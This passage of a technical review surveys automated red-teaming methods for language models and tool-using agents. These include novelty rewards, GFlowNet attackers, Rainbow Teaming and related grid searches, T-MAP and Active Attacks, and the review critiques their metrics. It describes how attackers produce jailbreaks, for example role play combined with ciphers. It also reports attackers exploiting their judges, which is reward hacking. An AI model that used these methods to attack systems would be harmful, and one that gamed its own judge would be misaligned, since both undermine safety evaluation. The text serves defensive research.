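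It's also hard to balance the weights. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that even with these terms, attackers either collapsed onto similar prompts or wrote varied prompts that failed. When Kwon and colleagues added curiosity rewards to a standard reinforcement learning attacker, it found four unique attacks on average instead of three, a difference within the variation between runs, and its attack success rate fell from 92% to 37%.

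### Treating success as a minimum

Adding success and novelty together creates a conflict, since a new attack that scores 0.8 for success may earn less than an old one that scores 0.95. *DiveR-CT* relaxes the demand for maximum success by using constrained optimisation, which in general has this form:

maximise novelty, subject to success score ≥ threshold

Once its attacks clear the harmfulness threshold, the attacker can increase its reward only by making them more varied. This suits red teaming because a developer usually needs to know that an attack works and has little use for a slightly higher judge score.

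If the threshold is too low, however, the attacker can fill its output with varied prompts that barely work. If it is too high, only the most reliable attacks qualify and the attacker's output narrows again. The result also still depends on how the system measures novelty, and padding can inflate that measurement.

### Generating the goals separately

Another approach is to give the trained attacker its goals instead of having it find them. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first have a language model write a long list of attack goals, or extract them from an existing dataset of human attacks. Each goal comes with an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. For a harmless injection goal, such as making the target recommend daily exercise, the judge is asked whether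 the reply urges daily exercise, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". For harmful content, the reward is the average of this probability and the score from a general moderation model.

When the only reward is for toxicity, an attacker can earn the maximum reward every time by repeating one reliable trick. Using a separate criterion for each goal forces it to produce many different outcomes. Beutel and colleagues also reward the attacker for staying close to an example attack for each goal, which gives it a different starting point each time.

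This approach did well on the usual measures of diversity, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attacker often used the same fairly small set of tactics for many goals.

They therefore added multi-step reinforcement learning. The attacker makes several attempts at a goal in sequence, each with access to the earlier ones. Each attempt earns reward for succeeding and for differing from the earlier attempts, with difference measured mainly by style and tactics rather than subject. Beutel and colleagues report that the full system remained highly effective and was considerably more diverse than earlier general methods. Differences that the style measure misses still earn no reward, and comparing attempts within a sequence doesn't by itself stop the attacker from repeating that sequence for the next goal.

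Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attackers methods as well as goals. They asked a larger model for 100 specific examples of each general goal and 20 ways to disguise a request, then combined these into 36,220 training instructions. The trained attackers tended to follow the suggested disguises, which probably explains why they lost so little diversity. In earlier experiments with one goal at a time, the attacks were simpler and more often exploited the judge. One attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described script because the program that checked for malware looked only for code.

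Generated goals can drift from what the tester meant. In the tests by Padmakumar and colleagues, both trained and untrained attackers had an ASR of zero on some goals because the process that wrote the instructions had changed important details of the goal. The attackers were therefore pursuing something the final check didn't test for.

### When a diversity reward broke training

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a diversity term to the reward. They first collected attacks from the untrained Qwen3-8B as a reference set. During training, attacks earned extra reward for low average similarity to this set, and this term counted as much as success.

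It helped in one configuration, where the attacker trained for one pass through the data with Qwen3-8B as both target and judge. The attacker's ASR fell slightly on the kinds of goals used in training but rose on new ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's.

They then added the same term to their best configuration, which used Gemma-3-12b-it as target and judge and trained for three passes. Training collapsed, and the attacker's ASR became extremely low even on familiar goals. They could not explain why. They suggest different settings might fix it but lacked the computing power to test this.

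The two configurations differ in target, judge and length of training, so the results don't show which difference mattered. The term is also an odd choice for its purpose, because it rewards distance from the untrained model's attacks rather than distance between the trained attacker's own attacks. An attacker could earn the full bonus by repeating a single prompt, as long as it was unlike anything in the reference set. It could also earn much of the bonus with text that fails as an attack. That would be consistent with the collapse, although nobody has shown that this happened.

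### Blocking rewards for known attacks

A stricter rule gives no reward at all for attacks that are too similar to one already found:

reward = 1 if the attack succeeds and its highest similarity to any stored attack is below a threshold; otherwise 0

This avoids the problem with adding up similarity over the whole history, because one close match is enough to block the reward. It also changes the GRPO advantages considerably. Suppose six of 16 attacks succeed, but five of them repeat a stored attack. If the reward depends only on success, all six get an advantage of +1.29. With blocking, the new attack gets +3.87 and the five copies get −0.26, the same as the failed attacks.

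How well the rule works depends on its similarity threshold. A high threshold lets through paraphrases of a known attack, as Tava's near-duplicate counts showed, but a much lower threshold could block a new method because it shares a topic with an old one.

Blocking also removes the attacker's feedback as discoveries become rarer. If none of the 16 attacks in a group is both successful and new, every reward and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. Progress can then stop while new attacks remain, and a developer might wrongly conclude that there are none left.

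Kwon and colleagues use a gentler version of the same idea. Their attacker learns partly from a stored collection of earlier attacks, to which they add a prompt only if its similarity to those already there is below 0.4. The attacker still earns reward for repeating an attack, but repeats can't fill up the collection.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

The methods so far add something to a system that maximises reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts were possible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a system that maximises reward would eventually write only the first. A GFlowNet would write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time.

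Lee and colleagues were the first to use GFlowNets for red teaming. Their reward multiplies two parts:

R(x) = (toxicity score)^(1/β) × (probability of x under an ordinary language model)^(1/γ)

The toxicity score summarises several replies from the target, and the second part favours natural text. The constants β and γ set the weight of each part.

To train the attacker, they use a loss called trajectory balance:

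loss = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z. Dividing by the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with three prompts, Z is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2. For real prompts, Z would be the sum of the rewards of every possible text, which nobody can compute, so the system has to learn an estimate of Z while it trains the attacker.

A poor estimate disrupts training. If the estimate in the example were 1 instead of 2, the loss would treat every prompt's probability as too low, and each update would raise the probability of whichever prompts were in the batch. Over many samples the effects of these updates would largely cancel out, but in a small batch they can favour prompts that happened to be sampled, which then come up more often.

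The reward can also be extremely uneven. Lee and colleagues give three prompts with nearly identical toxicity scores but log naturalness scores of −83, −88 and −26. The first two score lower mainly because they are longer and use less common words. The third prompt's total reward is more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the others, so an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would practically never write the first two. Giving toxicity more weight reduces this imbalance but encourages strange text that the judge scores too highly.

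Lee and colleagues address this with a second stage. They collect the first-stage prompts that meet minimum levels of toxicity and naturalness, then train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them all equally, which removes the enormous differences in weight. This stage takes less than 5% of the total training time. They report that the resulting attacks were more varied and effective than those from the other methods they tested.

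*DiveR-CT* argues that GFlowNet training gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. The loss uses only prompts that the attacker has written or stored, so the attacker must find a new method by chance before training can assign it the right probability.

A GFlowNet samples individual prompts, rather than attack families, in proportion to reward. Suppose one family has 1,000 possible wordings and another has ten, all with the same reward. A perfect GFlowNet would draw 99% of its prompts from the first family. It would avoid collapsing onto a single prompt but would still mostly repeat one attack family.

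### Removing the constant by comparing pairs

Stable-GFlowNet, the system by Kwon and colleagues, avoids estimating Z. It takes two prompts and compares the ratio of their probabilities with the ratio of their rewards:

loss = [log (π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log (R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

If one prompt has a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.3, the first should be three times as likely as the second. The constant Z divides both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio.

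Kwon and colleagues prove that this pairwise loss leads to the same ideal attacker as trajectory balance. Let f(x) = log π(x) − log R(x). The loss for a pair of prompts is the squared difference between their f values, and its average over random pairs is twice the variance of f. The variance is zero only if f is the same for every prompt, so each prompt's probability must be the same multiple of its reward. Since probabilities add up to 1, that multiple is 1/Z. The proof requires every prompt to have a positive reward and some chance of appearing.

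The pairs also make it possible to ignore noise. The target's replies vary, so two equally good attacks can receive slightly different rewards by chance. Stable-GFlowNet skips any pair whose rewards are too close together, a step called noisy gradient pruning. Kwon and colleagues tested each change with 1,024 prompts per attacker, using the same filter against nonsense text throughout:

| Training loss | Unique attacks | ASR |
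|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, with a learned Z | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch average in place of log Z | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median in place of log Z | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise comparison | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise comparison with pruning | 121 | 92.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer learning Z, and comparing pairs is only one way to do that. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that replacing log Z with the current batch's average or median works about as well. They argue that pairs are useful because they allow pruning, which gave the best result. But pruning produced only 11 more attacks than using the median, and the full system's count had a standard deviation of about 13 across three runs in the main experiment. The evidence for no longer learning Z is therefore much stronger than the evidence for pruning.

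Too much pruning causes a different failure by breaking the links between prompts. Unless the comparisons connect all the prompts, directly or through others, nothing determines how likely one group should be relative to another. When Kwon and colleagues set the pruning threshold high enough to break these links, the ASR stayed about the same but the number of unique attacks fell sharply.

They also tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer, a 16 × 16 grid with four reward peaks and added random noise. A small program that moved across the grid took the attacker's place. Trajectory balance largely missed one of the peaks, while pairwise comparison covered all four fairly well. Nobody has a comparable map of real attack families, so an attacker's coverage of them can't be checked in the same way.

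### Gibberish that fools the judge

All these rewards depend on the judge. Kwon and colleagues found that their toxicity classifier gave meaningless text scores of around 0.2 to 0.3. These scores are low, but almost any nonsense can get them, while a working attack is hard to find. Without a restriction on the text, attackers trained with either trajectory balance or the pairwise loss converged on gibberish and found no successful attacks.

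The usual way to prevent gibberish prompts is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under an ordinary language model, as Lee and colleagues do. This worked, but it kept the attacker close to prompts the ordinary model was already likely to produce, and the attacker found only 14 unique attacks with trajectory balance and 20 with pairwise comparison. Setting a minimum probability for the whole prompt raised these counts to 65 and 78. But this minimum penalises long prompts, because each added word lowers the total probability.

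Stable-GFlowNet averages the log-probabilities of only the seven least likely tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt and gives no reward if the average falls below a threshold. A long prompt or one with an unusual name can pass, but a prompt full of nonsense can't. The counts rose to 67 and 108. The best balance was at a threshold of about −10, and at −20 or below the attacker again found no successful attacks.

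Fluent prompts that the judge scores wrongly pass the filter with their full reward, so a GFlowNet keeps generating them in proportion to the error. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct the classifier's biases and that detecting the kinds of harm the classifier misses requires a better one.

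## Quality-diversity and novelty search

Besides using novelty rewards to change what an attacker learns, a search can avoid repeating itself by changing which attacks it keeps. This kind of search keeps an archive of attacks, alters them to write new ones, and follows a fixed rule about which to store. The model that writes the new attacks is often an ordinary language model with no attack training.

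### Novelty as the only goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took this idea furthest in 2011 with novelty search, which ignores success altogether. It scores each new candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest stored item, d₂ the distance to the next nearest, and so on. Candidates with high scores become the parents of later ones.

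Comparing a prompt with only its nearest neighbours can fix a fault in rewards that add up similarity over the whole history. In the earlier example, the history held nine copies of one attack and one copy of another. Repeating the single attack earned more than a new prompt with a similarity of 0.3 to each of the nine. With k = 1, the repeat scores 0 and the new prompt scores 0.7. But with k = 5, the repeat scores 0.8 and again beats the new prompt, because four of the repeat's five nearest neighbours are copies of the other attack.

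A search that doesn't reward success can produce more successes when the path to a solution passes through candidates that look worse. Lehman and Stanley studied this with simulated robots in mazes. If a dead end runs close to the exit, rewarding robots for getting nearer to the exit can trap the search in the dead end. Novelty search doesn't reward returning to the dead end, so it spreads through the rest of the maze and is more likely to reach the exit.

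An attack can depend on several changes that don't work on their own. Suppose an attack works only if it combines a fictional framing with an unusual encoding, and each change turns up in one of every 100 alterations. A search that keeps only successful attacks has to find both changes at once, which takes about 10,000 tries. If it also keeps prompts with just one of the changes and builds on them, it takes about 200.

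However, novelty alone is a poor guide when searching for adversarial prompts. Unlike a maze, which has a limited number of places to reach, the space of prompts contains endless new text that the target will answer harmlessly.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. The method that most red-teaming systems build on is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The user chooses some features, such as a prompt's topic and length, and divides each into categories. Every combination of categories is a cell in a grid, and each cell holds at most one solution. After storing some random solutions to start with, the search repeats four steps:

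1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Make an altered copy of it (a mutation).
3. Score the copy and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose the cell for role play holds an attack that scores 0.9, and the cell for misspellings is empty. The search discards a new role-play attack that scores 0.8 but stores a misspelled one that scores 0.2. The weak attack can then become the parent of a better one, in its own cell or another. Role-play attacks can't displace it, however many the search finds.

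### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Its grid combines ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as slang or role play, giving 100 cells.

In one example, the search starts from a stored prompt in the cell for criminal planning and role play, where the user poses as a professional thief. The search also draws a destination cell, here fraud with misspellings, and favours cells whose current prompts do poorly. A Llama 2 70B model then rewrites the prompt twice, first turning the thief into a con artist and then misspelling the words.

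If the new prompt's wording is too close to its parent's, the search drops it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. The judge votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The search then fills the cell with the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

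MAP-Elites assigns a solution to a cell after generating it, but Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and instructs the attacker to write a prompt for it. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that a classifier could put prompts in the wrong cells, and that an attacker not given a target cell might neglect whole categories. But the search never checks whether a prompt uses the style of its cell.

### What Rainbow Teaming found

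After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archive successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These attack success rates (ASRs) exclude discarded candidates. Most runs processed 16 prompts per iteration, or up to 32,000 candidates in total, to fill and improve the archive's 100 cells.

The cells are also broad. Any harmful answer about fraud counts as a success in a fraud cell, so the search can settle on whichever request is easiest. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave the system 100 specific attack goals and ten prompts for each, far fewer succeeded. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled 66 prompts successful, covering 41 goals, while the benchmark's own classifier labeled only eight successful, covering seven.

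The team then tested restricted versions of the system. One wrote every prompt from scratch instead of altering stored ones, and another altered prompts only within their own cells. Both had a lower ASR than the full system, which suggests that attacks from one cell help the search reach others. In a separate test, the system searched for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. It filled 97% of the cells when it built on stored questions and 90% when it started from scratch each time.

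Removing the similarity filter raised the ASR from 92% to 99% but made the archive much more repetitive. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and a standard compression program could shrink the archive about twice as much. Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. A full grid with a nearly perfect success rate can therefore contain far fewer different attacks than cells. Even with the filter, near-copies can enter the archive because the filter compares each prompt only with its parent.

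A final test replaced the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's scores. The ASR rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, a sign that the search had learned to exploit Llama Guard. The search also almost stopped updating the archive once the stored prompts had the maximum score of 1, since no new prompt could beat them. With comparisons, the updates continued, but once the grid is full, an update only replaces one attack with another in the same cell. A tester who watched only the updates could wrongly conclude that the search using scores had exhausted the target's weaknesses and that the search using comparisons was still discovering new ones.

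### Ruby Teaming's memory

Toh and colleagues' Ruby Teaming gives each cell a memory of the last three prompts that improved it, with a short critique of each. The attacker reads these before writing the next prompt for that cell. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, Ruby Teaming's ASR, again as a share of the archive, reached about 74% after 2,000 iterations. Rainbow Teaming had levelled off at just over 50% by then. Extending the memory to four prompts did not help. After 1,000 iterations, the ASR was 62% with a memory of two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four.

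The original Rainbow Teaming system had an attack success rate above 90% against the same model, so the flat curve was not caused by a limit of the target. Toh and colleagues could not reproduce that result and attribute the gap mainly to their attacker model, which was a tenth the size of the original. Their risk categories, starting prompts and judge also differed.

The flat curve also gave no sign that a whole category of failures had been missed. Rainbow Teaming succeeded in none of the ten cells for specialised advice, such as unqualified medical or legal guidance, while Ruby Teaming succeeded in seven.

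### More prompts in each cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) allows a cell to hold any number of prompts. Its search writes 20 candidates in each iteration, drops those with similar wording, and stores every remaining prompt whose reply the judge rates as unsafe with a probability above 0.6. After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, it stored an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

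Much of this hundredfold difference arises because Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell, no matter how many it finds. Both systems sort prompts by risk category and attack style, so the extra prompts don't add any categories.

Keeping more prompts may still help by giving the search more parents to choose from. For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. With one set of starting prompts, this version's ASR against Ministral 8B was 95.6%, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming, and its prompts were about as varied in wording. However, the search and the final evaluation used two sizes of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, as judges, so any blind spot they share would inflate the measured success.

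### Several specialised attackers

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines a grid with reinforcement learning. It trains four attackers and divides 11 attack styles among them. Every 400 training steps it reassigns the styles, favouring those that each attacker already produces most often. The attacker receives a cell to aim for, and its reward is the product of three probabilities from the judges:

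reward = P(reply is unsafe) × P(right risk category) × P(right attack style)

If all three are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If the prompt succeeds but has only a 0.1 probability of being in the requested style, the reward drops to 0.08. So an attacker can't earn the full reward in every cell by repeating one trick.

With 14 risk categories, the grid has 154 cells. On three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the system filled 96–98% of them. A single attacker trained as a GFlowNet filled 74–80%, and Rainbow Teaming filled 40–66%.

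These figures count a cell as filled even if its prompt fails. Before any search, an existing set of harmful requests filled 12% of the grid for Gemma 2 9B, or about 18 cells, but the average probability of an unsafe reply was only 0.12. After the search, the average across filled cells was 0.62 for the four specialised attackers and 0.67 for the single GFlowNet. The two averages were also within 0.05 of each other on the other two targets. The specialised attackers reached more cells, but their attacks were about as reliable as the single attacker's.

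Telling an attacker which cell to target accounts for part of the gain. Attackers trained only to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning, filled 60–73% of the grid, and 75–83% when each example was labelled with its cell. Doubling the number of specialised attackers from four to eight left coverage of Gemma 2 9B at 98%, although the total score rose by 6%. Coverage could hardly reflect further discoveries because so few cells were still empty.

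GPT-4.1 labeled the attack styles in both training and the main evaluation, so the attackers might have learned its quirks. To check this, the team had a different model relabel the finished attacks. The four-attacker system's total scores fell by 2–10%, but it still came first on every target. The team did not test whether a different list of styles would change the result.

### T-MAP and agents that use tools

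*T-MAP* (2026) adapts the grid to agents. Its grid combines eight risk categories with eight attack styles. An attack fully succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful task with its tools.

In each iteration, the system picks a successful prompt as the parent and a random destination cell. One model reads the agent's logs and notes why the parent worked and why the destination's current prompt fell short. The system also keeps a graph of tool calls that records how often, and why, each step from one tool to the next has succeeded or failed. The attacker uses these notes and the graph to write the new prompt.

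The main test gave each method 300 prompts in each of five environments, including email, a web browser and a file system, with GPT-5-mini as the agent. The share of cells whose best prompt led the agent to complete the harmful task averaged:

| Method | Completed attacks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 10.0% | 63.1% |
| Refining each cell's own prompt | 15.6% | 50.3% |
| Evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 23.1% |
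| T-MAP | 57.8% | 12.5% |

A single independent prompt per cell completed attacks in 1.9% of cells, so repeated independent attempts helped, but much less than building on earlier attacks. The Rainbow-style search found prompts that avoided refusals but then stopped improving, with many attacks only partly completed. T-MAP kept improving past that point.

*T-MAP* notes that filling the grid doesn't prove diversity, because an attacker could present one sequence of tool calls in different styles, so it also counts the different tool sequences that completed an attack. The T-MAP method found an average of 21.8 per environment, and the Rainbow-style search found 12.8. This count has no fixed maximum, and a program can compute it without judging whether two texts are similar. However, adding one harmless tool call makes a sequence count as new.

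Either source of guidance alone was enough for most of the gain in variety. In a separate comparison, the full system found 23.9 sequences, compared with 21.4 without the graph and 21.1 without the diagnosis of earlier attempts. The success rate fell more sharply, from 58.4% to 45.7% without the graph and 49.8% without the diagnosis.

### An archive that stopped growing

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) gives a clear example of saturation. Instead of rewriting text freely, the search uses templates to build each prompt from a main strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical scenario, and an encoding, such as plain text or a simple letter cipher. Six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length make 216 cells.

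The search ran for 30 generations of 30 attacks, or 900 prompts per target. It filled 36 cells, and the archive stopped growing around generation 20. Mitra reports this plateau for all four targets, but the run on the coding model Devstral lasted only 20 generations, so we can't tell whether its archive would have kept growing.

The plateau does not show that the targets had run out of failures, because a failed attack can fill a cell, as in Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming. The archive for Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew and levelled off even though the model did not comply with the attack in any cell. The best score for every strategy was 0.4, which stands for an ambiguous reply.

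A better explanation is that the search had run out of new kinds of prompt to generate. There are only 36 pairings of strategy and encoding, the same as the number of filled cells. Every attack put the same request into a template, so each pairing may have produced prompts in only one of the six length ranges, which would have limited the archive to 36 cells. The match could be a coincidence, since Mitra says only that the search found more than ten pairings per target. Even so, the space was small enough that drawing pairings at random with equal probability would produce all 36 after about 150 prompts on average, or five generations.

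Mitra likewise concludes that the budget was enough for this small space but that a larger space would need a larger budget. The search was limited to six strategies, so running it longer would not have revealed a seventh.

The study could also have missed failures within the cells it filled. Its judge looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". In a check of 50 replies, about 12% of the labels were wrong, mostly because the judge recorded evasive replies as refusals. In addition, a new attack replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a scale with just four levels. When every reply gets the same score, as happened with Claude, the scores can't guide the search.

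All the attacks used the same generic request for help with doing something harmful, without naming the harm. The results therefore don't show how failures vary between goals, and a reply that counts as compliance may contain nothing dangerous. The targets included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are several generations old, so current models may not have the same weaknesses.

The study provides some evidence for keeping half-finished attacks. GPT-4o-mini refused direct requests and role play, and gave only ambiguous replies to encoding alone. But a hypothetical scenario combined with a letter cipher scored 0.8, which counts as a success.

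A tester can find out whether a plateau comes from the target or the search by changing the search and keeping the target the same. The Ruby Teaming and T-MAP comparisons did this, and in both, the new search continued past the old one's plateau. Mitra did not run such a test but plans to use specific harmful goals and real multi-turn conversations in future work.

### The limit set by predefined categories

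A fixed grid has no cell for a method that its categories leave out. If an attacker invents a new method, the system files the prompt under an existing style and keeps it only if it beats the prompt already there. Even then, the number of filled cells stays the same. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed categories are a limitation and suggest that future systems could discover categories automatically.

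Adding features raises the maximum number of cells that can be filled but leaves fewer candidates for each one. Rainbow Teaming's 32,000 candidates average 320 for each of its 100 cells. A third feature with ten categories would reduce that to 32. The tester also has to think of the new categories in advance.

RainbowPlus removes the limit on prompts per cell but keeps the categories. T-MAP can count any number of tool sequences, but it doesn't use that count to decide which attacks to keep, and its archive holds only one attack in each of 64 cells.

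### Grouping prompts without a grid

A search can instead form its groups from the prompts it finds, without needing a list of categories. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tested a system that sorts similar prompts into "species" as it runs, and new species can form at any time. The system usually makes a new prompt by combining two from the same species, but it can combine prompts from different species if progress stalls. It stops breeding from any species that has not improved for seven generations.

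Grouping prompts into species requires a definition of similarity. Shelar and Desell compared embeddings with entailment, where a language model judges whether each of two prompts implies the other. They also compared two grouping methods. In the leader method, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring member. In the chain method (incremental DBSCAN), it can join by being close to other members, so prompts A and C can be linked through prompt B even if they have little in common.

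They first applied all four combinations to the same 3,139 prompts, with the same distance threshold of 0.10:

| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Members off the species' main topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Chain | 167 | 1.7% |
| Entailment | Leader | 463 | 6.6% |
| Entailment | Chain | 10 | 80.6% |

The number of "kinds" of prompt in one collection ranged from 10 to 463. With entailment and chains, one species held 96% of the prompts that belonged to any species. The threshold mattered just as much. With embeddings and chains, there were 167 species at a threshold of 0.10, 20 at 0.20 and one at 0.30. Without the grid, the count has no fixed maximum, but it depends heavily on these settings.

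The main experiment compared the four combinations with a control that had no species and chose parents from the best prompts overall. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 prompts and started from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target, and OpenAI's moderation model scored each reply for illicit content from 0 to 1. Each refusal's score was reduced by 15%.

| Version | Species at the end (median) | Mean score of the best 50 prompts (median run) |
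|---|---|---|
| No species (control) | none | 0.60 |
| Embedding, leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding, chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment, chain | 2 | 0.80 |

All four versions with species scored higher than the control, but Shelar and Desell give no confidence intervals for those differences. Their intervals for the chain method's advantage over the leader method both include zero. With embeddings, the estimated advantage was 0.05 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22). Ten runs were too few to establish which method finds stronger attacks.

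More species did not reliably produce better or more varied attacks. The version that ended with about two species tied for the highest score. In every version, the best 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this.

The clearest difference was in how many topics the strongest attacks covered. With embeddings and chains, 21 species had a best prompt scoring at least 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With entailment and chains, 70 prompts outside any species scored that high but covered only seven topics. Almost half of the 70 came from one starting prompt about attacking databases, and in the run the researchers inspected, many were paraphrases. These counts appear to pool all ten runs, because a typical run had no more than three species with a best score of 0.8 or above.

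The topic labels come from the 50 starting prompts, so the starting set limits this measure much as a grid would. Topics describe what a prompt asks for, so prompts on 20 topics could all use the same attack method. An earlier version of the system grouped prompts partly by the target's replies, which is closer to grouping them by the failure they cause. Shelar and Desell left the replies out this time to isolate the effect of the prompts' text, and they note that groups based on replies would depend on the target and judge.

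## What happens when the target is trained on the attacks found

Developers usually collect successful attacks to train the target to resist them, which is called adversarial training. Once the target resists a family of attacks, an attacker that is still learning no longer receives reward for that family and has to find another.

In the earlier example, method A succeeded in 30% of attempts and method B in 20%, so after ten rounds of training the attacker used B only once in 59 prompts. Suppose the developer now trains the target until A succeeds only 2% of the time. If the attacker keeps learning in the same way, B's share rises to 15% after one more round, 63% after two and 95% after three. But if training the target lowers A's success rate only to 25%, A is still the better method and the attacker stays with it. Weakening A also does not reveal a method C that the attacker never writes.

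### Robustness as a measure of returns

Adversarial training also offers another way to measure what extra attacks are worth. The developer trains one copy of the target on a smaller collection of attacks and another copy on a larger one, then tests both with attacks that neither has seen:

return on the extra attacks = ASR after the smaller collection − ASR after the larger collection

If unseen attacks succeed in 30% of tasks after the target is trained on the smaller collection and 20% after it is trained on the larger one, the return from the extra attacks is a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. This measure doesn't require a rule for deciding whether two prompts belong to the same family. A thousand extra paraphrases have a return of zero if training on them doesn't lower that rate, even if their wording varies widely.

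The result depends on the choice of unseen attacks and the training method as well as the collections. A target that refuses everything also has an ASR of zero, so the developer needs to check that the trained target can still do its ordinary work.

### Active Attacks: retraining the target during the search

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, built a search that makes the attacker move on by retraining the target. They started with the GFlowNet attacker by Lee and colleagues, which aims to write prompts in proportion to their reward, and added regular updates to the target:

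1. The attacker writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The attacker learns from these scores for 1,000 training steps.
2. Prompts that score above a threshold go into a permanent collection.
3. The target, under an instruction to refuse, writes a refusal to each collected prompt. The system then trains the target on these pairs of prompts and refusals.
4. The system resets the attacker to its original state, clears the store of prompts it was learning from, and starts a new round against the updated target.

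The standard run of 5,000 steps consists of five rounds of attack, with four target updates between them. Afterwards, a new attacker learns to imitate all the attacks collected.

The reset matters because an attacker that has narrowed onto one method may almost never use another. In the example with A and B, a reset would raise B from one prompt in 59 to one in two. Even if each round's attacker uses few methods, the attacks collected from all the rounds can cover many more. Training the final version of the target on this whole collection also reduces the risk that it loses its resistance to earlier attacks.

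To compare the method with the ordinary GFlowNet, Yun and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each, trained a separate copy of the target on each set, and attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. They did this for four small models:

| Target | Success of Active Attacks against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts | Success of GFlowNet against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts |
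|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

The paper reports a gain of more than 400 times, which is 31.28% divided by 0.07%. The two percentages come from different attackers against differently trained targets, so the ratio doesn't show how much more often the new attacker succeeds against the same target. The ratio is also unstable because the divisor is so close to zero. The same calculation gives about 40 for Gemma and 120 for Mistral, and it is undefined for Llama because the divisor is zero.

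The absolute rates are more informative, although they varied a lot across three runs, with standard deviations of 26 percentage points for Qwen and 37 for Gemma. Training on GFlowNet prompts stopped over 95% of GFlowNet's own attacks on every target, but an average of 24–31% of the other method's attacks still worked. Both training sets contained 1,024 prompts, so the number of prompts can't explain the difference.

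On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training the GFlowNet attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and updating the target added only 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%. Both methods made the same number of reward queries. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from updating the target and how much from resetting the attacker, since the full method does both.

Yun and colleagues also used the prompts found on Qwen2.5-1.5B to train nine other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. These models then blocked 97–99% of a mixture of attacks, including some from Active Attacks itself. When trained on GFlowNet prompts instead, the same models blocked between 56% and nearly 100%.

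### What the rounds added

Yun and colleagues found that the embedding distance between prompts could be high even when an attacker kept asking for the same kind of thing. The GFlowNet examples they show all seek someone's home address or location. They therefore sorted prompts into 11 categories of harm, plus one for harmless prompts, and measured how often two prompts fell into different categories, which is essentially Simpson's index.

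By this measure, diversity rose with each round and levelled off after about five. Yun and colleagues conclude that a few target updates are enough to cover the range of failures. The measure can't support that conclusion, because it has little room to rise once several categories are in use. Six equally common categories give an index of 0.83, and all 12 give only 0.92. It also measures the variety of harms rather than of attack methods.

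Some of the listed successes are doubtful too, including a question about the standard treatment for tetanus and one about how to get a US senator's phone number, which the target answered by pointing to the senator's official website. If the judge counts such prompts as attacks, target training teaches the model to refuse them, and the attacker moves on to other harmless questions that the judge misclassifies. The trained Qwen model did about as well as the original on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure whether it refuses reasonable requests.

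### GPT-Red: training both sides together

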